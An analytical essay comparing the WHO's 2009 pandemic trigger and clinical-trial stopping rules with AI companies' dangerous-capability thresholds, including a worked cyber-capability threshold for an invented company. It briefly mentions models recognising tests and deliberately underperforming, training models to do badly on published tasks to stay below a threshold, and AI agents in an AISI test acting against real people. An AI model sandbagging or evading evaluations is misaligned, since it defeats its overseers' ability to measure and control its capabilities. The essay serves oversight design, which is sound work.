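On 11 June 2009, the World Health Organization declared that the new H1N1 swine flu virus had reached the last of the six phases on its pandemic scale. That phase required outbreaks in the general community in at least two WHO regions. Nobody disputed that swine flu met the criteria, but people disagreed about whether meeting them should have counted as a pandemic.

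The WHO's pandemic phases measured how far a virus had spread, not how ill it made people. But the WHO had encouraged people to expect a pandemic to be severe as well as widespread. From 2003, its web page on pandemic preparedness described a pandemic as bringing "enormous numbers of deaths and illness". The WHO removed those words on 4 May 2009, after a question from a CNN reporter. The Council of Europe later cited the edit as evidence that the WHO had changed the definition so that it could declare a pandemic. The WHO replied that the sentence had been a description, not a definition.

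Doshi thinks both sides were partly right in *The elusive definition of pandemic influenza*. The deleted sentence had played no part in the formal criteria, but that was because the WHO had defined the phases without formally defining "pandemic influenza". The criteria had also changed. H1N1 would not have qualified under the 2005 guidelines because it was not a new subtype of the virus. The 2009 guidelines required only a new "reassortant", a virus that combines genes from existing strains.

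The WHO itself decided whether the trigger had been met, with advice from an emergency committee whose members it did not name at the time. This secrecy fed suspicion about advisers' links with drug companies. A review committee later found no evidence of wrongdoing, but criticised the WHO for failing to clear up the confusion and for being reluctant to admit its part in it. Governments chose their own responses, but they had prepared special plans for a pandemic, and the pandemic label helped to justify large and expensive measures against what turned out to be mostly ordinary illness.

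The indicator tracked spread accurately, but the catastrophe that many people took it to imply did not happen. Doshi argues that a pandemic label has to imply severity, because otherwise pandemics would not need plans separate from those for seasonal flu. Planners had concentrated on the disaster of 1918, but he notes that the pandemics of 1957 and 1968 were similar to seasonal flu, and sometimes milder.

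Requiring severity is difficult because officials have to decide before they can measure it well. *The swine flu vaccine, public attitudes, and researcher interpretations* mentions an early report in which 6.5% of hospital patients with the virus became critically ill and 41% of those died. Figures like these look alarming partly because they leave out everyone who was never ill enough to go to hospital. By the time of the declaration, the WHO thought the disease was about as severe as seasonal flu, except that it seemed to affect healthy young people more. It also worried that the virus might become deadlier.

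The review committee recommended measuring severity separately and continuing to define a pandemic by its spread. The WHO has since developed an assessment with separate indicators for how easily the virus passes between people, how serious the illness is, and its impact. *Establishing thresholds and parameters for pandemic influenza severity assessment, Australia* explains these indicators. This is better than adding severity to the old trigger, because spread can still trigger an early warning and the response can then be scaled to the harm.

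### Stopping rules in clinical trials

A medical trial may show that a treatment works, or does harm, long before the trial is due to end. Continuing then denies some patients the better option. But researchers who keep checking the results and stop at the first good one will often mistake chance for a real effect. If a treatment has no effect, testing at the usual 5% significance level both halfway through and at the end gives about an 8% chance of wrongly finding one.

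A stopping boundary keeps the total at 5% by dividing it among the planned checks. A common version of the O'Brien–Fleming rule limits the false-alarm risk used up by the time a fraction *t* of the data is in to

4 × (1 − Φ(2.24 / √*t*)),

where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *x*. This gives 0.3% at the halfway point, about 1.9% at three-quarters and 5% at the end. The boundary is therefore very strict early on, when the results are least reliable, and relaxes later. *Protocol for a randomised controlled trial of treatment of asymptomatic candidiasis* uses an O'Brien–Fleming rule with one interim check. To cross the boundary halfway through, the result must have a P value below 0.0031. At the end it needs only 0.0497, almost the usual 0.05.

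Suppose, as an invented example, that halfway through a trial, 100 of the 500 patients on a placebo have died. Under an ordinary test, the treatment would count as effective if 76 or fewer of the 500 treated patients had died. Under the stricter standard, 65 or fewer deaths would be needed to cross the boundary.

The researchers running a trial don't usually make this judgement. *Statistical analysis plan for the Alveolar Recruitment for Acute Respiratory Distress Syndrome* describes how an independent statistician sent interim results to a monitoring committee that included an outside epidemiologist, an intensive care doctor and a statistician. The investigators were to learn the results only if the committee found clear evidence of harm, so they couldn't adjust the rule to suit the results. The plan specified higher mortality with P below 0.01 as clear evidence of harm.

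Crossing a boundary doesn't automatically end a trial. The candidiasis protocol leaves the final decision to the trial's steering group. *Community-based interventions to prevent serious complications following spinal cord injury in Bangladesh* allows the committee to recommend stopping for benefit only if the advantages clearly outweigh the costs and risks and if the evidence is strong enough that it could be expected to influence patients' care. So committees have a good deal of discretion, but the plan sets out in advance what they should consider.

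PREVENT, one of the two successes among Kaplan and Irvin's later trials, ended this way. It tested low doses of the blood thinner warfarin in people at risk of another blood clot in a vein. About 7% of the placebo group had another clot each year. The researchers enrolled 508 people and followed them for an average of 2.1 years before stopping the trial early because warfarin was already proving effective. The indicator remained valid because the researchers counted new clots, which the drug was supposed to prevent.

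However, there was no clear difference in deaths when the trial stopped, and Kaplan and Irvin note that one might have appeared with full follow-up. Trials that stop early also tend to exaggerate the benefit, because lucky results are more likely to cross the boundary. In the invented example, a treatment that really prevents a fifth of deaths could cross the boundary only if it appeared to prevent about a third. *Overestimation of benefit when clinical trials stop early* studied this bias by simulating a million trials modelled on PREVENT. *Stopping randomized trials early for benefit* describes the resulting conflict for a monitoring committee, which owes current patients a treatment that works but also owes future patients an accurate estimate of how well it works.

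### Which triggers held?

| Trigger | Who judged it | Was the response automatic? | Did the indicator keep its meaning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of England's 7% | Official statistics for unemployment, the Bank for the knockouts | No, the Bank only had to reconsider | Partly, since slack remained |
| WHO's phase 6 | The WHO, with unnamed advisers | No, governments chose their responses | Yes for spread, no for severity |
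| Stopping boundary | Usually an independent committee | No, it leads to a recommendation | Yes, though early results exaggerate benefits |

Who has discretion, and when they have to commit, seems to matter more than whether the response is automatic. None of these responses was fully automatic, so automatic action can't explain why some triggers worked better than others. A monitoring committee has no product to sell and sees the results before the investigators do, so it largely avoids the commitment problem that AI companies face. A journal that accepts a registered report gives up its power to reject a disappointing result. The journals in COMPare had endorsed a standard but kept all their discretion, and they didn't publish most of the letters.

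The stopping rules also used indicators very close to what people cared about, such as deaths or blood clots. Unemployment was a less direct measure of economic slack, as geographic spread was of catastrophe, and both became less informative once they reached the threshold. The Bank's later decisions were easier to defend because it had written down exceptions, called knockouts, and warned early that unemployment could fall further. The WHO, by contrast, edited its web page during an outbreak.

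These lessons are tentative. Three policy triggers are too few to show which feature makes a trigger effective, particularly because clinical trials combine nearly all the good features. Trials also have conditions that are hard to reproduce elsewhere, including randomly assigned comparison groups and decades of practice on thousands of similar decisions. The evidence on pre-registration covers far more cases, but researchers mostly chose whether to register, so those who did may have been more careful and got different results anyway. PREVENT is an example of a trial that did stop. A fairer test of stopping rules would count how often trials continued after a result crossed the stopping boundary.

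## How should a threshold be written so that crossing it leads to action?

The stopping plan for a medical trial settles most disputes about how to respond to the results before the results come in. AI companies' thresholds leave many of those disputes unsettled, as a recent test of OpenAI's models shows.

On 1 December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published results from its hardest cyber range, a simulated network that a model tries to break into. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), this range had stronger security than an earlier one and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it on all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra on all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Constantin reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*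 (2026) that the median GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. AISI thought the results supported OpenAI's view that both models had reached the company's Critical threshold.

People can still dispute that on several grounds. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that AISI had switched off the model's safeguards, that no security team was watching the network, and that a setup error gave the model a head start. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a report by an outside testing company, found no successful attacks on "fully hardened" targets. OpenAI's definition of Critical also depends on the word "hardened" but sets no standard for it.

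Some of these objections are stronger than others. A head start weakens the result, but switching off the safeguards is a normal part of elicitation. OpenAI's threshold doesn't specify which objections count, so people can choose the ones that suit them.

### Why thresholds are hard to write

*Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* (Painter, 2025) describes the questions that companies bring to METR, where Painter leads the policy team. Companies ask which specific tests can serve as proxies for each dangerous ability, and whether those tests show that a model adds anything to what a search engine offers. They also ask whether they can afford the security measures. A start-up with 30 employees might have to stop its research and put everyone to work on security.

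Painter also worried that companies' reports read like explorations of what a model can do. To show that a model lacks an ability, testers have to give it harder and harder tasks until it fails, and few outsiders check whether they did. Such tasks are getting hard to make. METR designed AI research problems to take a person eight hours, and models soon did roughly as well on them as people do in the first two hours.

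METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template policy for companies behind the leaders, publishes two scores for each ability. Below the lower score, the company is confident that a model lacks the ability. The higher score is its best guess at how a model with the ability would perform. If a model scores in between, it is unclear whether it has the ability, and by default the company must add the safeguards or halt. The company must halt in any case if it can't confirm within four weeks of starting the tests that its security is good enough.

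### Proposals to write the rule down first

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities. A company must state which results would have changed its conclusion. For full credit, it must also state whether it pre-registered that interpretation, publicly or with a credible third party. Taken literally, this means a company can get full credit even if it says it did not pre-register.

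Their model answer is more useful. An imaginary company tells the British and American testing institutes, before it runs any tests, that it will raise a model's risk tier if at least three of these five things happen:

- The model beats the average expert on two or more benchmarks.
- It raises novices' success by at least 30 percentage points.
- Testers get past its safeguards at least 40% of the time.
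- Internal tests show a major increase in the threat in at least four scenarios.
- More than half of an expert panel thinks a safe release needs stricter safeguards.

An outsider could apply most of this rule without asking the company what it meant. However, the figure for getting past safeguards measures the company's filters as much as the model. Of two equally capable models, the one with better filters might meet only two conditions and stay in the lower tier. That may be fine when deciding whether to release the model, but not when deciding how well to guard it against theft.

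Two proposals from 2026 supply other parts of a threshold. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a reporting format, records whether developers published a test's design before building the test. Publishing first keeps them from shaping the test around a model they have already seen. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) recommends that researchers disclose how many prompts and models they tried beforehand. If another AI model grades the answers, it also recommends that they name that model's version and decide what happens when it refuses to grade.

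A rule can cover models that don't exist yet. For *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026), researchers registered their data, settings and cut-offs in March 2026, along with criteria for which future models would count. They then applied the rule to six models released later. This shows that people can write such a rule, but it isn't evidence that a company would obey one when obeying is expensive.

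### A threshold, field by field

The table fills in a threshold for an invented company that worries about its models carrying out cyberattacks on their own.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Construct | After one instruction and with no further human help, the model can take control of the network of an organisation that has 500 to 5,000 staff and meets a named national security standard |
| Indicators | **A:** takes over a private simulated network with automated defenders in at least 30% of attempts. **B:** succeeds 80% of the time at attack tasks that take an expert 35 hours. **C:** takes over copies of at least two of five real networks, lent by their owners |
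| Linking argument | Each step from these results to real organisations, the evidence for it, and the finding that would refute it |
| Elicitation | Safeguards off, best available tools, up to $10,000 per attempt, every setup reported. Tests every three months and whenever training compute has quadrupled |
| Cut-off | Crossing: two indicators reached. Alert: one indicator reached, or 80% success at 5-hour tasks |
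| Uncertainty | If the margin of error includes the cut-off, testers repeat the test once with twice as many attempts. If the result is still unclear, the indicator counts as reached |
| Judge | Three specialists, appointed by AISI, who see the results when the company does and rule within 14 days |
| Default | An indicator counts as reached if nobody can run the test or the judges can't agree |
| Response | Alert: the company informs AISI and starts building the safeguards. Crossing: it halts training and all use except testing until the judges confirm that the safeguards work |
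| Deadline | Safeguards ready six months after an alert. A halt begins within 24 hours of a crossing |
| Objections | Listed separately below |
| Amendment | Nobody edits the original. A new version needs 60 days' notice and applies only to models whose training starts afterwards. The judges must approve any loosening |
| Expiry | Each indicator lapses after 12 months. Without a replacement, it counts as reached |

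Replacing the word "hardened" in a threshold with a published standard lets outsiders look up what the threshold requires. Someone still has to choose the standard, and a poor choice would make the threshold too easy or too hard to reach. But any debate over the choice happens before anyone knows which standard would let the company avoid acting.

The linking argument is the chain of inferences that validity theorists require, written down where others can challenge it. For indicator C, one step is that the lent networks resemble those of other organisations of the same size. A survey showing that the volunteers had unusually weak security would refute that step.

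The spending limit in the elicitation field matters because better-funded attempts succeed more often. AISI tested models with up to 100 million tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes) and found that performance would probably keep improving beyond that. A limit of $10,000 is about 60 times the cost of the median Zero Energy run, and a criminal gang could still easily afford it. The rule about quadrupled compute comes from METR's template and is meant to catch a model that improves quickly between scheduled tests.

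Small samples make the uncertainty field necessary. A model with a true success rate of 30% has about a 15% chance of succeeding at most once in ten attempts, so one success in ten is weak evidence that its true rate is below 30%. Allowing only one repeat stops testers from rerunning the test until they get the answer they want.

The judges get 14 days in response to a complaint by McCaslin and colleagues that safety teams have sometimes had only hours or days with the results before a release. They suggest that companies report how long the teams had and describe any notable disagreement about what the results meant.

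The default has to cover tests that nobody can run, because this has already happened. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) recounts that AISI paused its highest-risk hacking tests after AI agents in one of them took action against real people. AISI reported the incident in August and could not resume most of its testing until the end of September. In between, OpenAI declared that Astra had reached the Critical threshold and released it. If a missing result counts as reaching the threshold, a company has a strong reason to help testers stay in operation. But a tester can then halt a company by doing nothing, which is a good argument for approving more than one tester.

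The amendment rule borrows from *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026), a study of how well language models reason about physics. The researchers lock the predictions, prompts, pass marks and grading scripts in a file before they collect any data, and they don't edit that file even if they later find a real flaw. METR's template allows changes, provided that a committee reviews each one at least two weeks before the company adopts it and the company keeps a public changelog. Flaws can be fixed sooner this way, but a company could also change the cut-off after a worrying test and before the release.

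### Which objections will count?

The objections field is the most direct defence against explaining a result away. Before the first test, the company lists the complaints that could overturn a positive result and gives up the rest:

| Objection to a positive result | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A setup error gave the model a head start | Allowed | Real attackers wouldn't have it |
| The model had seen the solutions | Allowed | It might fail against an unfamiliar network |
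| A tester helped it | Allowed | The construct excludes human help |
| The safeguards were off | Renounced | The threshold concerns ability, and thieves could remove the safeguards |
| The network was a simulation | Renounced | Nobody may test on unwilling victims |
| No human security team was watching | Renounced | The automated defenders in A stand in for one |
| The model only used known methods | Renounced | The victim suffers the same harm |
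| Rivals' models can do it too | Renounced | This affects who else should respond, not whether the model crossed |

If an objection is allowed, the test is rerun within 30 days with the fault fixed. The response stays in force until the new result is in, so the company gains nothing by objecting slowly. If this list of allowed objections had applied to Zero Energy, the setup error would have led to a rerun, and the other two caveats in Thesis9 would have had no effect.

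A company may give up an objection that later turns out to be right. Simulated networks, for example, might prove easier than real ones for a reason nobody foresaw. The amendment rule lets the company reinstate the objection for future models, but the current model still counts as having crossed the threshold. This will occasionally be unfair, but the company has to accept that if its promise is to mean much.

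### How sure does anyone have to be?

Let *p* be the probability that a model has crossed the threshold, *C*<sub>f</sub> the cost of a false alarm, and *C*<sub>m</sub> the cost of a miss, meaning the extra loss from failing to respond to a real crossing. Responding risks an expected loss of (1 − *p*) × *C*<sub>f</sub>, and not responding risks *p* × *C*<sub>m</sub>. The company should therefore respond when

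*p* > *C*<sub>f</sub> / (*C*<sub>f</sub> + *C*<sub>m</sub>).

If a false alarm does 1 unit of harm and a miss does 20, an alert is justified once the probability of real danger exceeds 1/21, or about 5%. The threshold for a halt is higher because an unnecessary halt does more harm than an unnecessary alert. If it does 10 units of harm and a miss still does 20, the threshold is 10/30, or about 33%.

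Even without good estimates of how bad each error would be, the formula can be used in reverse to infer how a company weighs them. A company that won't act until a crossing is more likely than not is treating a false alarm as being as bad as a miss. One that wants to be 95% sure is treating a false alarm as 19 times worse than a miss, which would be odd if a miss could lead to attacks on hospitals. *Building the ethical AI framework of the future* (2026) proposes pre-registering the thresholds at which an AI system may proceed, partly because registration makes this trade-off explicit. The paper presents only a design, with no results yet.

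### How many indicators should it take?

Suppose that each of the three indicators catches 70% of real crossings and gives a false alarm for 10% of models that haven't crossed. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one indicator catches a real crossing is 1 − 0.3³, or 97%, and the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.9³, or 27%. The other rules follow in the same way:

| Rule | Real crossings caught | False alarms | Both figures if the indicators always agree |
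|---|---|---|---|
| Any one | 97% | 27% | 70% and 10% |
| Two of three | 78% | 3% | 70% and 10% |
| All three | 34% | 0.1% | 70% and 10% |

"Two of three" is better than a single indicator on both counts, but only because the indicators' errors are independent. If the indicators always agree, the company learns no more from three tests than from one. Real tests fall between full independence and constant agreement. They may share the same software or designers, and a model that recognises one test as a test may recognise all of them and deliberately underperform. The invented threshold therefore uses a simulation, a set of timed tasks and copies of real networks, in the hope that their errors have different causes.

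Now suppose that, before the tests, there is a 10% chance that the model has crossed. With independent errors, Bayes' rule gives:

| Indicators reached | Probability of a crossing | What the bars of 5% and 33% imply |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4% | Carry on |
| One | 8% | Alert |
| Two | 64% | Halt |
| Three | 97% | Halt |

This is why the hypothetical threshold requires one indicator for an alert and two for a halt. Correlation between the indicators would make the highest and lowest probabilities in the table less reliable. If the indicators always agree, reaching all three means only a 44% chance of a crossing, and reaching none still means a chance of nearly 4%. The probabilities also depend on the starting estimate. If it were 5%, reaching a single indicator would imply only about a 4% chance of a crossing, just below the level that triggers an alert.

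### How early should the alert go off?

The alert level must be low enough to leave time for a response. Suppose that a model's ability, measured by the length of the tasks it can complete, doubles every 4 months. Tests take place every 3 months, so a model could pass the alert level just after one test and go unnoticed until the next. Safeguards then take 6 months to build. Ability can therefore grow for 9 months before they are ready, which is 2.25 doublings, or a factor of 2<sup>2.25</sup> ≈ 4.8. If elicitation also understates the model's ability by a factor of 1.5, the total factor is 4.8 × 1.5, or about 7. The alert level must then be one-seventh of the dangerous level, which is why the invented company pairs 35-hour tasks with an alert at 5 hours.

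The answer depends heavily on the doubling time, and estimates of it keep changing. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives an estimate of 8 months from November 2025 and another of 4.7 months from February 2026. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that the research firm Lyptus estimated 5.7 months.

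| Doubling time | Dangerous level divided by alert level | Alert, if 35-hour tasks are dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months (AISI, November 2025) | 3.3 | 10.7 hours |
| 5.7 months (Lyptus) | 4.5 | 7.8 hours |
| 4.7 months (AISI, February 2026) | 5.7 | 6.2 hours |
| 4 months (the example) | 7.1 | 4.9 hours |
| 3 months (invented) | 12 | 2.9 hours |

A company that set a fixed alert level in November 2025 would have found it far too high three months later. It would do better to pre-register the formula, name whose estimate of the doubling time it will use, and calculate the alert level from those.

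Preparing safeguards in advance helps more than testing more often. Monthly tests would only lower the factor from 7.1 to about 5. If the company had the safeguards nearly ready, so that the response took one month, the factor would fall to 3.

Even an alert set at one-seventh may come too late. By May 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was succeeding every time at five of AISI's six tasks longer than eight hours, so it would already have set off the invented company's alert. OpenAI declared Astra Critical about four months later, but the invented company needs six months to respond. The comparison is loose because nobody has shown that Critical ability corresponds to 35-hour tasks, but it gives no reason to think the example is too cautious.

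The calculation also assumes smooth growth, but AISI found that GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview were well above the earlier trend, and that a later version of Mythos Preview completed a range that no model had solved before. The jump from GPT-5.6 Sol, which never solved Zero Energy, to GPT-6 Astra, which always did, is even steeper. Testing a model repeatedly during training is the best protection against jumps, and no alert level can replace it.

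The six-month deadline is also tight because a similar hacking ability may be freely available elsewhere by the time the invented company has finished its safeguards. AISI estimates that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's safeguards, trail the leading closed models in hacking by 4 to 7 months. An alert should therefore trigger a warning to hospitals, banks and other likely targets as well as work inside the company.

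### Objections to fixing it in advance

**Fixed tests go out of date.** The Zero Energy range took five months to design, build and secure, and models solved it the first time AISI used it. Constantin quotes AISI's chief executive as writing, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026), a personal essay by a METR researcher, predicts that if progress continues at its current rate, no benchmark from 2026 or earlier will be able to rule out dangerous abilities by mid-2027.

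The template therefore keeps the construct fixed and lets the indicators expire. When testers replace an indicator, they can run the old and new versions on the same older models to check that the new cut-off is about as hard to reach. Replacing an indicator is expensive. The METR researcher calculates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialists' time and easily cost a million dollars, not counting the work of writing the tasks. Each replacement is also a chance to move the threshold without anyone noticing, which the comparison on older models makes harder but not impossible. And if nobody can make a test hard enough, every indicator will eventually lapse and count as reached. The company would then have to halt until its safeguards satisfied the judges, which may be the right result but is a large commitment.

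Another remedy is to add AI defenders to the tests. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) did this in simulated networks. Without defenders, AI attackers succeeded 41% to 100% of the time. With Claude Opus 4.6 defending, the attackers took control of none of the 15 machines in one scenario. In another, they needed three times as long and took control of 45% fewer machines. Such tests should stay useful for longer and resemble real attacks more closely. But if testers upgrade the defender with every new model, an attacker could become far more dangerous to an ordinary hospital while its score stays the same. The threshold therefore has to fix the defender at a level that ordinary organisations have.

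**Publishing a test makes it easier to train a model for a particular score.** After Astra scored 100% on a public hacking benchmark, OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers, so it built a private version from 20 flaws disclosed more recently. A company that wants to stay below a threshold could train a model to do badly on the published tasks, or remove only the material they cover, leaving the underlying ability almost intact.

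Publishing the rule and keeping the tasks secret solves both problems. Before testing starts, the company or its tester deposits the tasks with an outside institute and publishes a digital fingerprint of the file, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed the file. The tasks become public when the indicator expires. Until then, outsiders can't check whether the tasks are any good, so a mistake like the head start in Zero Energy could go unnoticed for a year.

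A fixed rule will sometimes halt a harmless model, and it will miss a dangerous one whose strengths lie outside the tests. The template can reduce the misses by letting judges declare a crossing on other evidence, such as a real attack, but cancel one only through an allowed objection. Painter suggests that triggers could rest on incident reports or on how much a company's own staff use a model, because task-based tests are running out.

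This rule would cause more unnecessary halts, each lasting up to a month while testers repeat a faulty test. Judges may also become too cautious if nobody blames them for false alarms. Making them publish their estimate of *p* would help, since anyone could then compare it with the bar. Painter's 30-person start-up might still refuse to adopt the rule, because it is voluntary.

**False alarms reduce trust.** Suppose the invented company's models stay below the threshold for a year, and errors are independent from one quarterly test to the next. The chance that at least one indicator gives a false alarm is 1 − 0.73⁴, or about 72%. If two of the three indicators must be reached in the same test, the chance of a false crossing is about 11%. If the company had to halt every time a single indicator was reached, staff and customers would soon stop believing the alarms.

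If the company matches its response to the strength of the evidence, most false alarms will cause little disruption. It can also publish the expected false-alarm rate with the threshold, so that a false alarm in the first year doesn't look like a failure of the system. But people may treat an alert that triggers only a small response as a formality, and sceptics can correctly point out that more than nine in ten alerts based on a single indicator will be false. The company could answer by keeping a public record of how its alerts turned out, but at one or two alerts a year, it would take a long time to show that its 8% figure is accurate.
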